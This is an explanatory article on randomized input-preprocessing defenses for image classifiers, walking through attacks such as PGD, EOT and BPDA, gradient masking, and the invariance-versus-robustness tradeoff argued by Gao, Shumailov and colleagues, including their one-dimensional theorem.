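# The tradeoff between invariance and robustness in stochastic preprocessing defenses

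## How randomized preprocessing is meant to stop adversarial examples

A stochastic preprocessing defense is meant to protect a machine-learning classifier from inputs altered to fool it. The defense applies a random transformation to each input before the classifier receives it, such as rotating an image by a random angle or adding random noise to its pixels. Researchers have proposed many such defenses since about 2017, mostly for image classifiers, hoping that attackers would struggle to tailor an input to a transformation they cannot predict. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that these defenses face a tradeoff, because the more consistently a classifier labels inputs correctly despite the random transformation, the less protection the transformation provides.

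### Adversarial examples and the attacker

An image classifier computes a score for each class and returns the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is an input x′ so close to an ordinary input x that the two look the same to a person, yet the classifier gives x′ a wrong label. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a king penguin that a standard network labels correctly. Adding a faint pattern of pixel changes makes the network label it "chihuahua". An attacker can aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or for a specific one chosen beforehand (a targeted attack), which is harder.

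Researchers define "very close" with a perturbation limit, ε, because an attacker with no limit could replace the penguin with a real chihuahua. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. A typical choice is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the overall size of the change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change.

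A threat model states what the attacker knows and may do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker for randomized defenses as one who knows the network's architecture and weights, the defense, and the probability distribution of its randomness, but not which random value will be drawn at prediction time. Other work considers weaker attackers. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the network. The "gray-box" attacker in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) has the network but does not know that its inputs are transformed first. A defense can look strong against such an attacker merely because the attacker knows so little.

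### The random transformation and the label

Let F be the base classifier, the network that receives the preprocessed input. The defense draws a random parameter θ from a randomization space, meaning the set of values θ can take together with their probabilities, and applies the corresponding transformation t_θ. The defended classifier is then

F_θ(x) = F(t_θ(x)).

F alone, with no preprocessing, is the undefended classifier.

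Random rotation is the simplest case. Gao and colleagues test a version in which θ is an angle drawn uniformly from −90 to +90 degrees. Random rescaling, the defense of Xie and colleagues, resizes a 299 × 299 image to r × r pixels, where r is a random whole number from 299 to 330, and then places the result at a random position on a black 331 × 331 square. An image of side r fits on that square in (331 − r + 1)² ways, which gives 12,528 patterns across all values of r. With added noise, θ is an array of random numbers, one for each pixel value, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise. Randomized smoothing, which allows a proof of robustness, uses the same kind of noise.

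Since F_θ can return different labels for the same image, the defender needs a rule for choosing one. The rule that requires the least computation is to accept the label from a single draw. A majority vote returns the most frequent label over n independent draws. A third rule averages the network's numerical outputs over the n draws and returns the class with the highest average. Voting and averaging can produce different labels. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and three draws give "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. The vote is two to one for cat, but the average probability of cat is only 0.38, so averaging returns dog. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that averaging probabilities worked better than voting in its experiments, though most earlier work had used voting.

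How many draws a defender needs depends on how much the output varies from one draw to the next. Xie and colleagues used one draw in their experiments and averaged 30 in a competition entry. Guo and colleagues averaged over 30 random crops of each image. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports 500 or more draws for defenses with large randomization spaces, and Gao and colleagues use 500 throughout their main experiments. Each draw requires another pass through the network, so more draws mean more computation for every prediction.

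### How attackers search, with and without randomness

Most white-box attacks use the gradient: the list of numbers that tells, for each pixel, how a small change would raise or lower the classifier's loss, its measure of error. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the clean image x₀ with true label y and repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ + α · sign( ∇L( f(t_θ(xᵢ)), y ) ) ].

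Here f denotes the network's class scores, L the loss, ∇ the gradient with respect to the image, and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, so every pixel moves by α in the direction that increases the loss. Π then keeps each pixel within ε of its value in x₀. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

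Randomness interferes with the gradient. If the defense has just turned the image by 40 degrees, the gradient shows how to fool the network at 40 degrees, and the next draw may be −15. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. At each step the attacker makes m draws θ₁, …, θₘ of their own from the known distribution and follows the mean gradient:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇L( f(t_θⱼ(xᵢ)), y ) ) ].

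The attacker looks for one perturbation that works on average over the randomization space, so it doesn't need to guess the defender's draw. An attack with k steps and m draws per step requires k × m gradient computations. Ten steps with five draws each take as much computation as fifty steps with one draw each, and Gao and colleagues compare attacks on that basis.

Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. The attacker then runs the real transformation in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This approximation is often the identity function, because the transformed image still resembles the original. Athalye and colleagues named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

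EOT and BPDA both address gradient masking, a general problem in testing defenses. It occurs when a defense leaves the attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. A weak attack then fails, and the defender may mistake the failure for robustness. Athalye and colleagues list some symptoms of masking. One is that an attack with no limit on ε fails. Such an attack should always succeed, so the search must be at fault. Another is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. A third is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. The team examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and judged that seven depended on gradient masking.

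Random transformations are an obvious suspect here, because noise in the gradient is something an attacker can average away.

### Three ways of counting success

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and still labels 40 of those 80 correctly after an attack. Its clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs it labels correctly, is 80%. Its accuracy under attack is 40%, which is those 40 images out of all 100. Its conditional robust accuracy is 50%, which is the same 40 images out of the 80 it labelled correctly before the attack. If the classifier is randomized, accuracy under attack is an average over the random draws, so an image labelled correctly on seven of ten draws counts as 0.7.

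Two classifiers can rank in opposite orders on the two robustness measures. Suppose a second classifier gets only 50 of the 100 images right, and still gets 30 of those right under attack. It is less accurate than the first both on clean images and under attack (30% against 40%), but its conditional robust accuracy is higher, at 60%, because its mistakes on clean images shrink the denominator. Gao and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the conditional measure, and their experiments follow a similar convention. For untargeted attacks, they discard images that the model already got wrong and report the share of the rest that the attack causes it to misclassify. Xie and colleagues chose 5,000 test images that all their undefended networks classified correctly, so undefended clean accuracy is 100% by construction.

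### Why designers trusted randomness

Guo and colleagues gave the clearest early argument for randomized defenses. They reasoned that an attacker has to find a perturbation that changes the prediction for the entire distribution of images the network might receive, which is harder than changing it for one image. They favoured two defenses that are random and hard to compute gradients through. Total variation minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image consistent with them. Image quilting reassembles the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing at random among the ten patches that best match each spot. They also tested random cropping. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaging over 30 random crops let a standard network classify 40 to 60% of attacked images correctly. The most one could expect was 76%, and the undefended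 network failed on nearly all attacked images.

The results improved much more when Guo and colleagues trained the network on images transformed in the same way. A network trained on quilted images withstood 80 to 90% of attacks computed against a different, ordinary network. In their gray-box comparison, networks trained on crops reached 45% accuracy under an iterative attack called DeepFool, compared with 2% for a network with ensemble adversarial training, a rival method that trains on adversarial examples. The transformations lowered accuracy on clean images, to between 65 and 70% for the three trained defenses. None of these tests involved an attacker who took the random transformation into account.

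Xie and colleagues started from a different observation. Iterative attacks tend to overfit, in that the perturbation suits one exact network and loses its force if the image shifts or changes size even slightly. A random shift should therefore break it, and the attacker cannot compensate without knowing which shift is coming. Their method needed no retraining and cost only 0.7 to 2.7 points of clean accuracy. They tried it against a strong iterative attack devised by Carlini and Wagner, using the Inception-v3 network:

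| What the attacker prepared for | Accuracy with random rescaling |
|---|---|
| the undefended network | 96.9% |
| one fixed pattern of size and position | 97.4% |
| 21 fixed patterns at once | 62.9% |

The undefended network's accuracy under the attack in the first row was 0%. Xie and colleagues granted that an attacker who prepared for all 12,528 patterns would be stronger still, but called this "computationally impossible". In hindsight, the fall in accuracy to 62.9% at 21 patterns was a warning. A 2017 competition also provided outside evidence for the method. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method came second among 107 entries, while the same network without the random layers came 56th. The organizers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), confirms the second place. However, the contest's attackers had not designed their attacks for this defense.

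In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) studied networks that label every pixel of an image. They found that adversarial examples were less effective after transformations to which the network was not invariant, meaning those that change its output. However, the benefit was marginal once the attacker accounted for the transformation.

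Athalye and colleagues then broke both of the 2017 defenses. They cut accuracy to 0% against the strongest of Guo and colleagues' transformations, using the smallest perturbation from the original tests. They also reached 0% against random rescaling, with ε at 0.031, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws. EOT can estimate the average gradient well enough from a modest sample of the 12,528 patterns, so the supposed impossibility of trying them all did not matter. According to Gao and colleagues, 30 draws per step sufficed.

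One response was to add more randomness. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many individually weak transformations into a defense called BaRT. According to NVIDIA's companion article, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team could defeat each of the 25 transformations alone every time. But an attacker facing up to ten of them, picked at random for each image, must find a single perturbation that works against every combination. With ten transformations, ImageNet accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 36%, while clean accuracy fell from 76 to 65%. The claimed 24-fold improvement is relative to the 1.5% accuracy of an adversarially trained network. Unlike the designers of the 2017 defenses, the team attacked its own defense with EOT and BPDA.

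The article also points to the amount of computation an attack requires. Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's specialised servers, and the team compared this to cryptography, where it is enough for an attack to require too much computation to be practical. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this type of argument. They wrote that if two defenses are equally robust but one takes ten times as long to attack, the extra time does not make it more robust. That seems right for a white-box evaluation, although computing time may still matter to an attacker with limited resources.

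The attack on BaRT needed better gradients more than a larger budget. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 88%. Its accuracy under attack was 52% when the attack used approximate gradients throughout, as in the original evaluation, and 25% when it used exact gradients for the transformations that had them. They also tuned their own random-transformation defense to be as robust as possible. Its accuracy was 71% under a standard EOT attack but 6% under an improved one. Gao and colleagues later found that even attacks without EOT can break several of the older defenses.

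## The argument premise by premise

Researchers had broken these defenses one at a time, usually with an attack tailored to each one. Gao and colleagues looked for a weakness that all of them share and found it in the step designers use to recover the accuracy lost to random transformations.

### Invariance and three ways to obtain it

A network trained on ordinary photographs makes many mistakes on photographs that someone has rotated, blurred or covered with noise. A defender who adds such transformations therefore has to make the classifier's label depend less on the draw. Gao and colleagues call the defended classifier invariant if

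F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ in the randomization space and every input x.

"Every input" includes images that an attacker has altered. The definition does not involve correct labels, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" meets it perfectly.

Practical classifiers fall short of this strict condition, so the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* also defines a rate of invariance,

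R = Pr[F_θ(x) = F(x)].

R is the probability, over a random draw of the transformation and a random clean input, that the defended and undefended classifiers give the same label. If the transformation changes the label in 8 of 100 cases, R is 92%. R is calculated only on clean images, so even if it is 100%, the defended classifier could behave in any way on images that an attacker has changed.

Defenders have three ways to raise the rate. The usual one is to train the network on images altered by the random transformation until it labels them correctly. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post on their work, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues describe this as teaching the model to ignore the preprocessing.

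Majority voting reduces the variation between predictions without changing the network. Suppose there are two classes and a single draw agrees with F 60% of the time. A vote over 101 draws then agrees with F about 98% of the time. But voting favours whichever label single draws give most often, so if they agree with F only 40% of the time, the same vote disagrees with F about 98% of the time.

The remaining method puts a denoiser, a model that removes noise from images, between the random transformation and the classifier. Diffusion purification works this way, and Gao and colleagues expect it to face the same tradeoff as a retrained classifier.

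Outside security, invariance is an advantage. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that averaging a network's outputs over transformed copies of an input works better than training on transformed copies, and that both work better than using neither.

### The dilemma in five premises

Written out in full, the argument against stochastic preprocessing runs as follows.

1. A defense is useful only if the defended classifier F_θ is nearly as accurate on clean inputs as the undefended classifier F.
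2. F_θ can be that accurate only if it gives the same label as F on nearly all clean inputs.
3. If F_θ agrees with F on nearly all clean inputs, it also agrees with F on nearly all the altered inputs that fool F.
4. If F_θ agrees with F on an altered input that fools F, that input fools F_θ too.
5. For most images, a white-box attacker can find an altered version that fools F.

Conclusion: for most images, a white-box attacker can fool any useful defense of this kind.

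Gao and colleagues argue more briefly that if the classifier is invariant, its labels and gradients are the same as they would be without the transformation, so the defense should not work. Their version omits Premise 3 because their strict definition of invariance already covers altered images. The premise becomes necessary if invariance means only the invariance that training on clean data can achieve, which is agreement across transformations on most ordinary inputs.

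Designers still face parts of this dilemma in practice. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) lists the loss of clean accuracy under heavy noise as a known limit of randomized defenses. *MOAT* (2026) describes a defense that combines random resizing with filtering and JPEG compression to counter attacks that make vision networks waste computation. The most aggressive settings held the attack's success rate to 2.3% but reduced clean accuracy, so the designers chose a middle setting. This supports the premise that strong transformations reduce accuracy, but leaves open whether training the network to recover that accuracy would have made the attacks effective again.

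### The exact case and the approximate case

Premise 4 has a two-line proof. Let x′ lie within ε of an image whose true label is y.

If x′ fools F, then F(x′) ≠ y.
If also F_θ(x′) = F(x′), then F_θ(x′) ≠ y, so x′ fools F_θ.

When the equality holds for every θ, x′ fools the defended classifier on every draw, so adding votes does not help. The same is true of targeted attacks, since F_θ returns the attacker's chosen label whenever F does. The attacker can find x′ with ordinary PGD against F, without EOT or even a copy of the transformation. The proof requires F_θ and F to agree only at x′, and it does not depend on the label of the clean image x.

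Partial agreement gives bounds instead of an equality. Two classifiers that give an image the same label are either both right or both wrong, so their clean accuracies can differ only because of images on which they disagree. Writing d_clean for the rate of disagreement on clean inputs, which equals 1 − R,

acc(F) − d_clean ≤ acc(F_θ) ≤ acc(F) + d_clean.

For the attack, take each image on which the attacker can fool F and choose one altered version x′ that does so. (If F mislabels the image anyway, x′ can be the image itself.) Let d_adv be the rate at which F_θ and F disagree on these fooling inputs, averaged over the defense's draws. F_θ can label such an x′ correctly only by disagreeing with F. On all other images, the best F_θ can do is to be right every time. Therefore

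acc_attack(F_θ) ≤ acc_attack(F) + (1 − acc_attack(F)) · d_adv.

Accuracy under attack thus rises by at most d_adv. A stronger attack, aimed at F_θ itself, can only lower the left-hand side.

Suppose F is right on 95% of clean images and on 5% under attack. If the defense changes 4% of the labels on clean images, clean accuracy stays between 91% and 99%. If it changes 10% of the labels on fooling inputs, accuracy under attack is at most 5 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5%. To reach 50%, the defense would have to correct at least 47% of those labels. Replacing one wrong label with another counts as disagreement but does not improve accuracy.

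These bounds apply to accuracy under attack, not to conditional robust accuracy.

Premise 2 can also be stated quantitatively. Wherever F_θ and F disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the error rate of F_θ is at least d_clean minus the error rate of F. If F is wrong on 5% of clean images and the defense changes the label on 30%, the defended classifier must be wrong on at least 25%. If F and F_θ are both accurate, they must therefore agree on most clean images.

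Premise 3 remains to be examined. The rates d_clean and d_adv come from different images, and no mathematical relation links them. A defense must limit d_clean to be useful and have a high d_adv to provide protection, so the tradeoff is unavoidable only where the two rates rise and fall together.

### Agreement on clean inputs and agreement everywhere

An experiment in *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) shows both possibilities within one defense. The defense protects an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. It uses an energy-based model, a network that assigns low values to natural-looking images. Before classification, the defense moves the image toward lower values in many small steps, adding fresh Gaussian noise at each one. It then averages the classifier's outputs over many such runs. The team attacked the classifier alone,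 with ε at 8/255, and passed the resulting images through the defense.

| Steps of purification | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on images made to fool the base classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 95.9% | 0.01% |
| 1,500 | 84.1% | 78.9% |

With 10 steps, the defense hardly affects clean accuracy and offers almost no protection, as the dilemma predicts. With 1,500 steps, the classifiers can disagree on at most 20.6% of the clean images, the sum of their error rates, but they disagree on at least 78.9% of the attacked images. Premise 3 therefore fails for this defense, although the protection lowers clean accuracy by 11 points.

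A high disagreement rate on one set of fooling inputs gives only an upper bound on the protection, because the attacker can choose any perturbation within the limit. A defense that corrects the label at one fooling input may fail to correct it at a nearby one, and some inputs that do not fool F may fool F_θ. When Hill and colleagues attacked the whole defense with EOT and BPDA, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 54.9%, and a better attack might lower it further.

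This freedom makes premise 3 easier to satisfy than it looks. The attacker needs only one altered version of each image on which the defended classifier repeats F's mistake. Attackers also have some control over how an altered image responds to noise. Gao and colleagues describe a detector that flags images whose labels are unusually stable under Gaussian noise, because noise tends to change the labels of clean images more readily than those of images produced by PGD. Xie and colleagues had relied on the opposite tendency, hoping that a random shift would undo an attack. Gao and colleagues report that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated the detector every time by producing altered images that respond to noise as ordinary ones do.

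Gao and colleagues allow that premise 3 could fail. They advise future designers to separate robustness from invariance, and one option they mention is a defense whose variance "only applies to adversarial inputs". Mixtures of classifiers, which choose a network at random for each prediction, are one attempt at such a defense. Gao and colleagues therefore did not consider the tradeoff logically necessary for every use of randomness.

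The distinction also affects what counts as a perfect denoiser. Gao and colleagues expect diffusion purification to add no robustness if its denoising step is perfect. That follows if "perfect" means returning the image that entered the defense, including the attacker's perturbation, since the defended classifier is then invariant on every input. A designer of purification defenses would more likely call a denoiser perfect if it returned the clean image behind the altered one. Such a denoiser would leave F's label for every clean image unchanged and correct every fooling input whose clean original F classified correctly. With d_clean at zero and d_adv high, there would be no tradeoff. Only experiments can show how close a real denoiser comes to either ideal.

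### Equal labels and equal gradients

Gao and colleagues mention both gradients and labels in their informal argument, but their definition of invariance covers only labels. A transformation can preserve the labels and still change the gradients completely. For example, one of the transformations in BaRT rounds each pixel value to one of a random number of levels. If the levels are fine enough, the label may never change. But a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient through the defense is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who runs PGD on the defended classifier without correcting for this will make no progress, even though every image that fools F still fools F_θ.

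The missing gradient bears on premise 5, that the attacker can find the fooling inputs. It is a small problem for a white-box attacker, who can ignore the defense and compute gradients on F, or run BPDA on the defended classifier. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to the defense brought the accuracy of networks defended by JPEG compression or BaRT close to zero. The missing gradient may delay a black-box attacker for much longer.

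For evaluators, this gap is a form of gradient masking. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a strong attack that drove most of the deterministic defenses tested to nearly 0% robustness. Against defenses that randomly mask or replace parts of the text, measured robustness stayed above 60%, although there was reason to expect the true figure to be quite low. The paper attributes this to randomness obstructing the search, so that the attack misses many adversarial examples. High measured robustness is therefore weak evidence that a defense changes the label on inputs that fool the model.

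Training for invariance may even make gradients more useful to an attacker. Gao and colleagues compared perturbations computed against networks trained with different amounts of noise, and found that the perturbations were smoother for networks trained with more noise. They concluded that training a network to tolerate noise also smooths its gradient, which removes some of the obstruction the noise was meant to create.

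### The undefended classifier and other deterministic classifiers

It is also unclear what an invariant classifier is supposed to agree with. Over enough draws, a majority vote or an average of outputs gives the same label nearly every time. Hill and colleagues define their defended classifier as the expected output over all purification runs, which is a fixed function of the image even though each run is random.

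However, a fixed function need not be F. In the voting example above, if fewer than half of the draws at some x′ agree with F, voting makes the disagreement permanent. A defended classifier can therefore give the same output on every draw, for both clean and altered images, and still correct F's mistakes. Premise 3 does not follow from stability, which only requires the draws to agree with each other. In Gao and colleagues' Gaussian example, the vote does converge to the original classifier. Randomized smoothing is the best-known case in which the vote converges to something more robust.

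Trained invariance raises the same issue, because training changes the base classifier from F to a new network, G. If G is invariant to the transformation, the exact proof shows that the defended classifier is as easy to fool as G, but not that it is as easy to fool as F. Suppose F has 0% accuracy under attack and G has 20%. The defense then also has 20%, all of it due to the training, and the defender could remove the random transformation at prediction time without reducing this accuracy. Premise 5 would have to hold for G, but a network trained on noisy images may be harder to fool than one trained on clean images.

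Gao and colleagues' definition of invariance uses the same F on both sides of the equation, but the rate of invariance in their theorem compares the adjusted, defended classifier with the undefended one from before the adjustment. A defense could score well on one comparison and badly on the other.

Fixed mechanisms appear to provide much of the robustness of some randomized defenses. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares three such defenses, including randomized smoothing and diffusion purification, with deterministic versions of the same defenses, and reports similar or equal robustness under PGD. This supports Gao and colleagues' doubts that randomness provides the protection. It also shows that a defense can remain more robust than the undefended classifier after its randomness is removed.

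### Similarly named tradeoffs

Research on adversarial examples describes several other tradeoffs involving robustness, accuracy or invariance, but none of them depends on the defender transforming inputs at random.

The most general tradeoff is between accuracy and robustness. *Can we have it all?*, by Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, builds on a standard illustration of it by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the true label with probability p, and many faint ones. Together the faint features predict the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse each of them with a tiny change. The most accurate classifier relies on the faint features and is easy to fool, while a robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature and makes more mistakes. This conflict comes from the data, so it affects deterministic classifiers too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge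 that adversarial training also reduces accuracy, but they argue that stochastic preprocessing is different because it introduces errors on purpose and its apparent robustness results from those errors.

Kamath and colleagues study a network's invariance to rotations and shifts. They define the rate of invariance as the share of test images whose label stays the same after a random rotation. This is nearly the same formula that Gao and colleagues use, but here the network has no preprocessing defense. In Kamath and colleagues' mathematical example, shifting an input scrambles the pattern formed by its faint features. A classifier with at least 97% accuracy on the original inputs can fall to 85% or less on shifted ones. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee invariance, and this tradeoff is separate from the general one between accuracy and robustness. They prove that if accuracy on randomly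 shifted inputs is 1 − η, accuracy under attack is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p. With p at 0.7 and 90% accuracy on shifted inputs, the limit is about 61%.

The effect also appeared in their experiments on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network had 44.9% accuracy under attack and 33.1% on randomly rotated images. Adding rotations of up to 180 degrees to the adversarial training raised accuracy on rotated images to 53.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 32.8%. Retraining the adversarially trained network on rotated images alone reduced its accuracy under attack to zero. Training for invariance can therefore make the base classifier itself less robust, apart from any effect on a preprocessing defense. An experiment that compares a defense before and after such training has to separate the two effects, at least if the base classifier was robust to begin with.

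*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example. One class consists of a single grey image with a white dot, and the other of the same image with a black dot. A linear classifier that can use the dot's position can separate the classes with a margin of 2. If it must give the same label wherever the dot appears, it can use only the image's overall brightness, and the margin shrinks to 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. This is about 0.07 for a 28 × 28 image. An attacker can then cross the boundary by changing every pixel very slightly.

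Singla and colleagues also varied how shift-invariant networks were by changing the padding around their images, and the more invariant networks were less robust. One exception was on artificial data made of regular waves, where shifted copies add little that is new. There, the shift-invariant network was more robust than the ordinary one. Gao and colleagues describe this line of work as orthogonal to theirs because it measures the robustness of the model, while they measure what the preprocessing adds.

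Attackers can also use rotations. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves, for a simple classification task, that robustness to small pixel changes conflicts with robustness to rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker. A classifier withstands pixel changes by relying on one strong feature, and the attacker can defeat it by moving that feature elsewhere in the image.

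*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses "invariance" in almost the opposite sense. Its "invariance-based" adversarial examples change what an image shows without changing the classifier's label. In one case, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the classifier still labels it 3. This invariance is a fault because the classifier ignores a change that matters, whereas invariance to a defense means ignoring the irrelevant changes that preprocessing makes.

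Tramèr and colleagues show that robustness within too large a perturbation limit produces such errors. One handwritten-digit model was proven to be 87% accurate against any perturbation up to an ε of 0.4. On digits altered within that limit, it agreed with human labels only 60% of the time when a program made the changes and 12% of the time when people made them. The proof guarantees only that the model keeps its original label, which is wrong once the digit has changed. The exact proof about preprocessing rests on a similar condition, since x′ counts as fooling the classifier only if ε is small enough that y is still the true label of x′.

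## A one-dimensional example and the theorem

No general theorem links a defense's agreement with F on clean inputs to its agreement with F on altered ones. Gao and colleagues therefore proved their tradeoff for one small classification task, simple enough that every accuracy has a formula. They present it as a setting where the tradeoff provably exists, and use experiments for real images.

### The task and the defense

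Each input is a single number x with a label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, written N(1, 1), and inputs labelled −1 follow N(−1, 1). The two bell curves overlap around zero, so every classifier makes some mistakes. The most accurate one goes by the sign of the input:

F(x) = sgn(x),

which returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. It is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

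The attacker may move x by up to ε in either direction. Since the classifier has a single threshold, the best move is to lower x if its label is +1 and raise it if its label is −1. The attacker needs no gradient to find this move, and knowing the defense's random draw would not change it.

The defense adds a random number θ to the input, with θ drawn from N(1, σ²). The mean of 1 pushes every input to the right, and σ determines how much the push varies. Gao and colleagues chose this form to represent defenses that randomize inputs and also shift their distribution, as a blur moves photographs away from the sharp ones a network learned from. The defended classifier is

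F_θ(x) = sgn(x + θ − k).

Training can change only the threshold k. After the transformation the two classes have means 0 and 2 and variance 1 + σ².

### From undefended to trained and voted

Write s for √(1 + σ²), the standard deviation of the transformed inputs within a class. Then

clean accuracy = ½ [ Φ(k/s) + Φ((2 − k)/s) ],

accuracy under attack = ½ [ Φ((k − ε)/s) + Φ((2 − k − ε)/s) ].

In both formulas, the first term is for inputs labelled −1 and the second is for inputs labelled +1. Conditional robust accuracy is the second formula divided by the first. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* works out the case σ = ε = 1.

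Without the defense, an attacker with ε = 1 lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 50%. Conditional robust accuracy is therefore 50/84.1, or 59.4%.

Next the defender adds the noise but leaves the threshold at k = 0. The inputs labelled −1 are now centred on the threshold, so the classifier gets only half of them right. It gets 92.1% of the inputs labelled +1 right, for an average accuracy of 71.1%. Conditional robust accuracy rises to 70.4%.

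Training on transformed inputs moves the threshold to k = 1, midway between the new class means. Clean accuracy recovers to 76.0%, but conditional robust accuracy falls to 65.8%. Some errors remain because a single draw of noise can still push an input across the threshold.

Finally, the defender takes a majority vote over many draws. With k = 1, the classifier returns the sign of x + (θ − 1), and θ − 1 is equally likely to be positive or negative. More than half of the draws therefore return the sign of x. The vote converges to sgn(x), the undefended classifier, so both accuracies return to their original values.

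| Stage (σ = ε = 1) | Rate of invariance | Clean accuracy | Conditional robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | – | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| noise, untrained (k = 0) | 75.0% | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| noise, trained (k = 1) | 81.8% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| trained and voted | 100% | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The invariance rates come from evaluating the paper's formula for R(k), the rate at threshold k. In their blog post, Gao and colleagues describe the sequence as a defense that first adds variance to gain robustness and then removes the variance to recover accuracy.

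The apparent gain arises because the untrained defense often returns +1 where F returns −1, even when −1 is correct. Suppose an attacker moves an input labelled +1 from 0.6 to −0.4, so that F misclassifies it. The untrained defense returns +1 whenever θ exceeds 0.4, which happens in 72.6% of draws, so it usually classifies the attacked input correctly. But it mislabels a clean input at −0.4 with label −1 in the same 72.6% of draws. Both rates fall to 34.5% after training and to zero after voting.

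### The theorem and its proof

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* proves in Theorem 1, for this task only, that the robustness the defense provides strictly decreases as the defended classifier recovers its accuracy by becoming more invariant to the noise. Robustness here means conditional robust accuracy.

The theorem has four assumptions. The classifier uses no defense except the added noise, so it has the form sgn(x + θ − k). Training controls invariance only by moving k. The defender votes only after training has improved invariance, and then uses enough votes for the result to settle. Finally, σ and ε are both set to 1, a simplification that Gao and colleagues say loses no generality.

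Three lemmas describe what happens as k approaches 1 from either side, before any voting.

- Lemma 1: the rate of invariance R(k) strictly increases.
- Lemma 2: conditional robust accuracy strictly decreases.
- Lemma 3: clean accuracy strictly increases.

Each proof differentiates the relevant quantity with respect to k and checks the sign. For Lemma 1, the derivative of R(k) is a positive multiple of

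exp(−k²/4) · erf(1 − k/2) − exp(−(k − 2)²/4) · erf(k/2).

The error function erf is a rescaled version of Φ that increases from −1 to 1, with erf(0) = 0. If k is between 0 and 1, the first exponential is larger than the second because k is closer to 0 than to 2, and the first erf is larger because 1 − k/2 exceeds k/2. The difference is therefore positive and R(k) increases. If k is negative, the second erf is negative, so the difference is again positive. At k = 1 the two products are equal. For k above 1, the products swap roles in the same argument, so the difference is negative and R(k) decreases.

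The derivatives in the other two lemmas are simpler. The derivative of clean accuracy has the sign of e − eᵏ, and that of conditional robust accuracy has the sign of eᵏ − e, so one is positive exactly where the other is negative.

Corollaries to the lemmas deal with voting, which Gao and colleagues treat as reducing the variance of the noise. For any k from 0 to 2, a smaller σ raises clean accuracy and lowers conditional robust accuracy. At k = 1, voting also brings the rate of invariance to 100%. The theorem follows from the lemmas and corollaries.

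The order of training and voting matters. If the defender votes without training (k = 0), the result converges to sgn(x + 1) rather than F, because voting removes the variation in the push but leaves its average of 1. This classifier always gives the same input the same label, but it agrees with F on only about 76% of clean inputs.

The appendix contains two minor errors that do not affect the theorem. It gives the conditional robust accuracy of the untrained defense as both 67.7% and 70.4%. The correct figure for σ = 1 is 70.4%, while 67.7% is the value at k = 0 with zero variance, which is also what the untrained defense would score after voting. One formula for clean accuracy omits a factor of ¼ and would give values above 100%, but a constant factor does not change where the function rises or falls.

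### The denominator does the work

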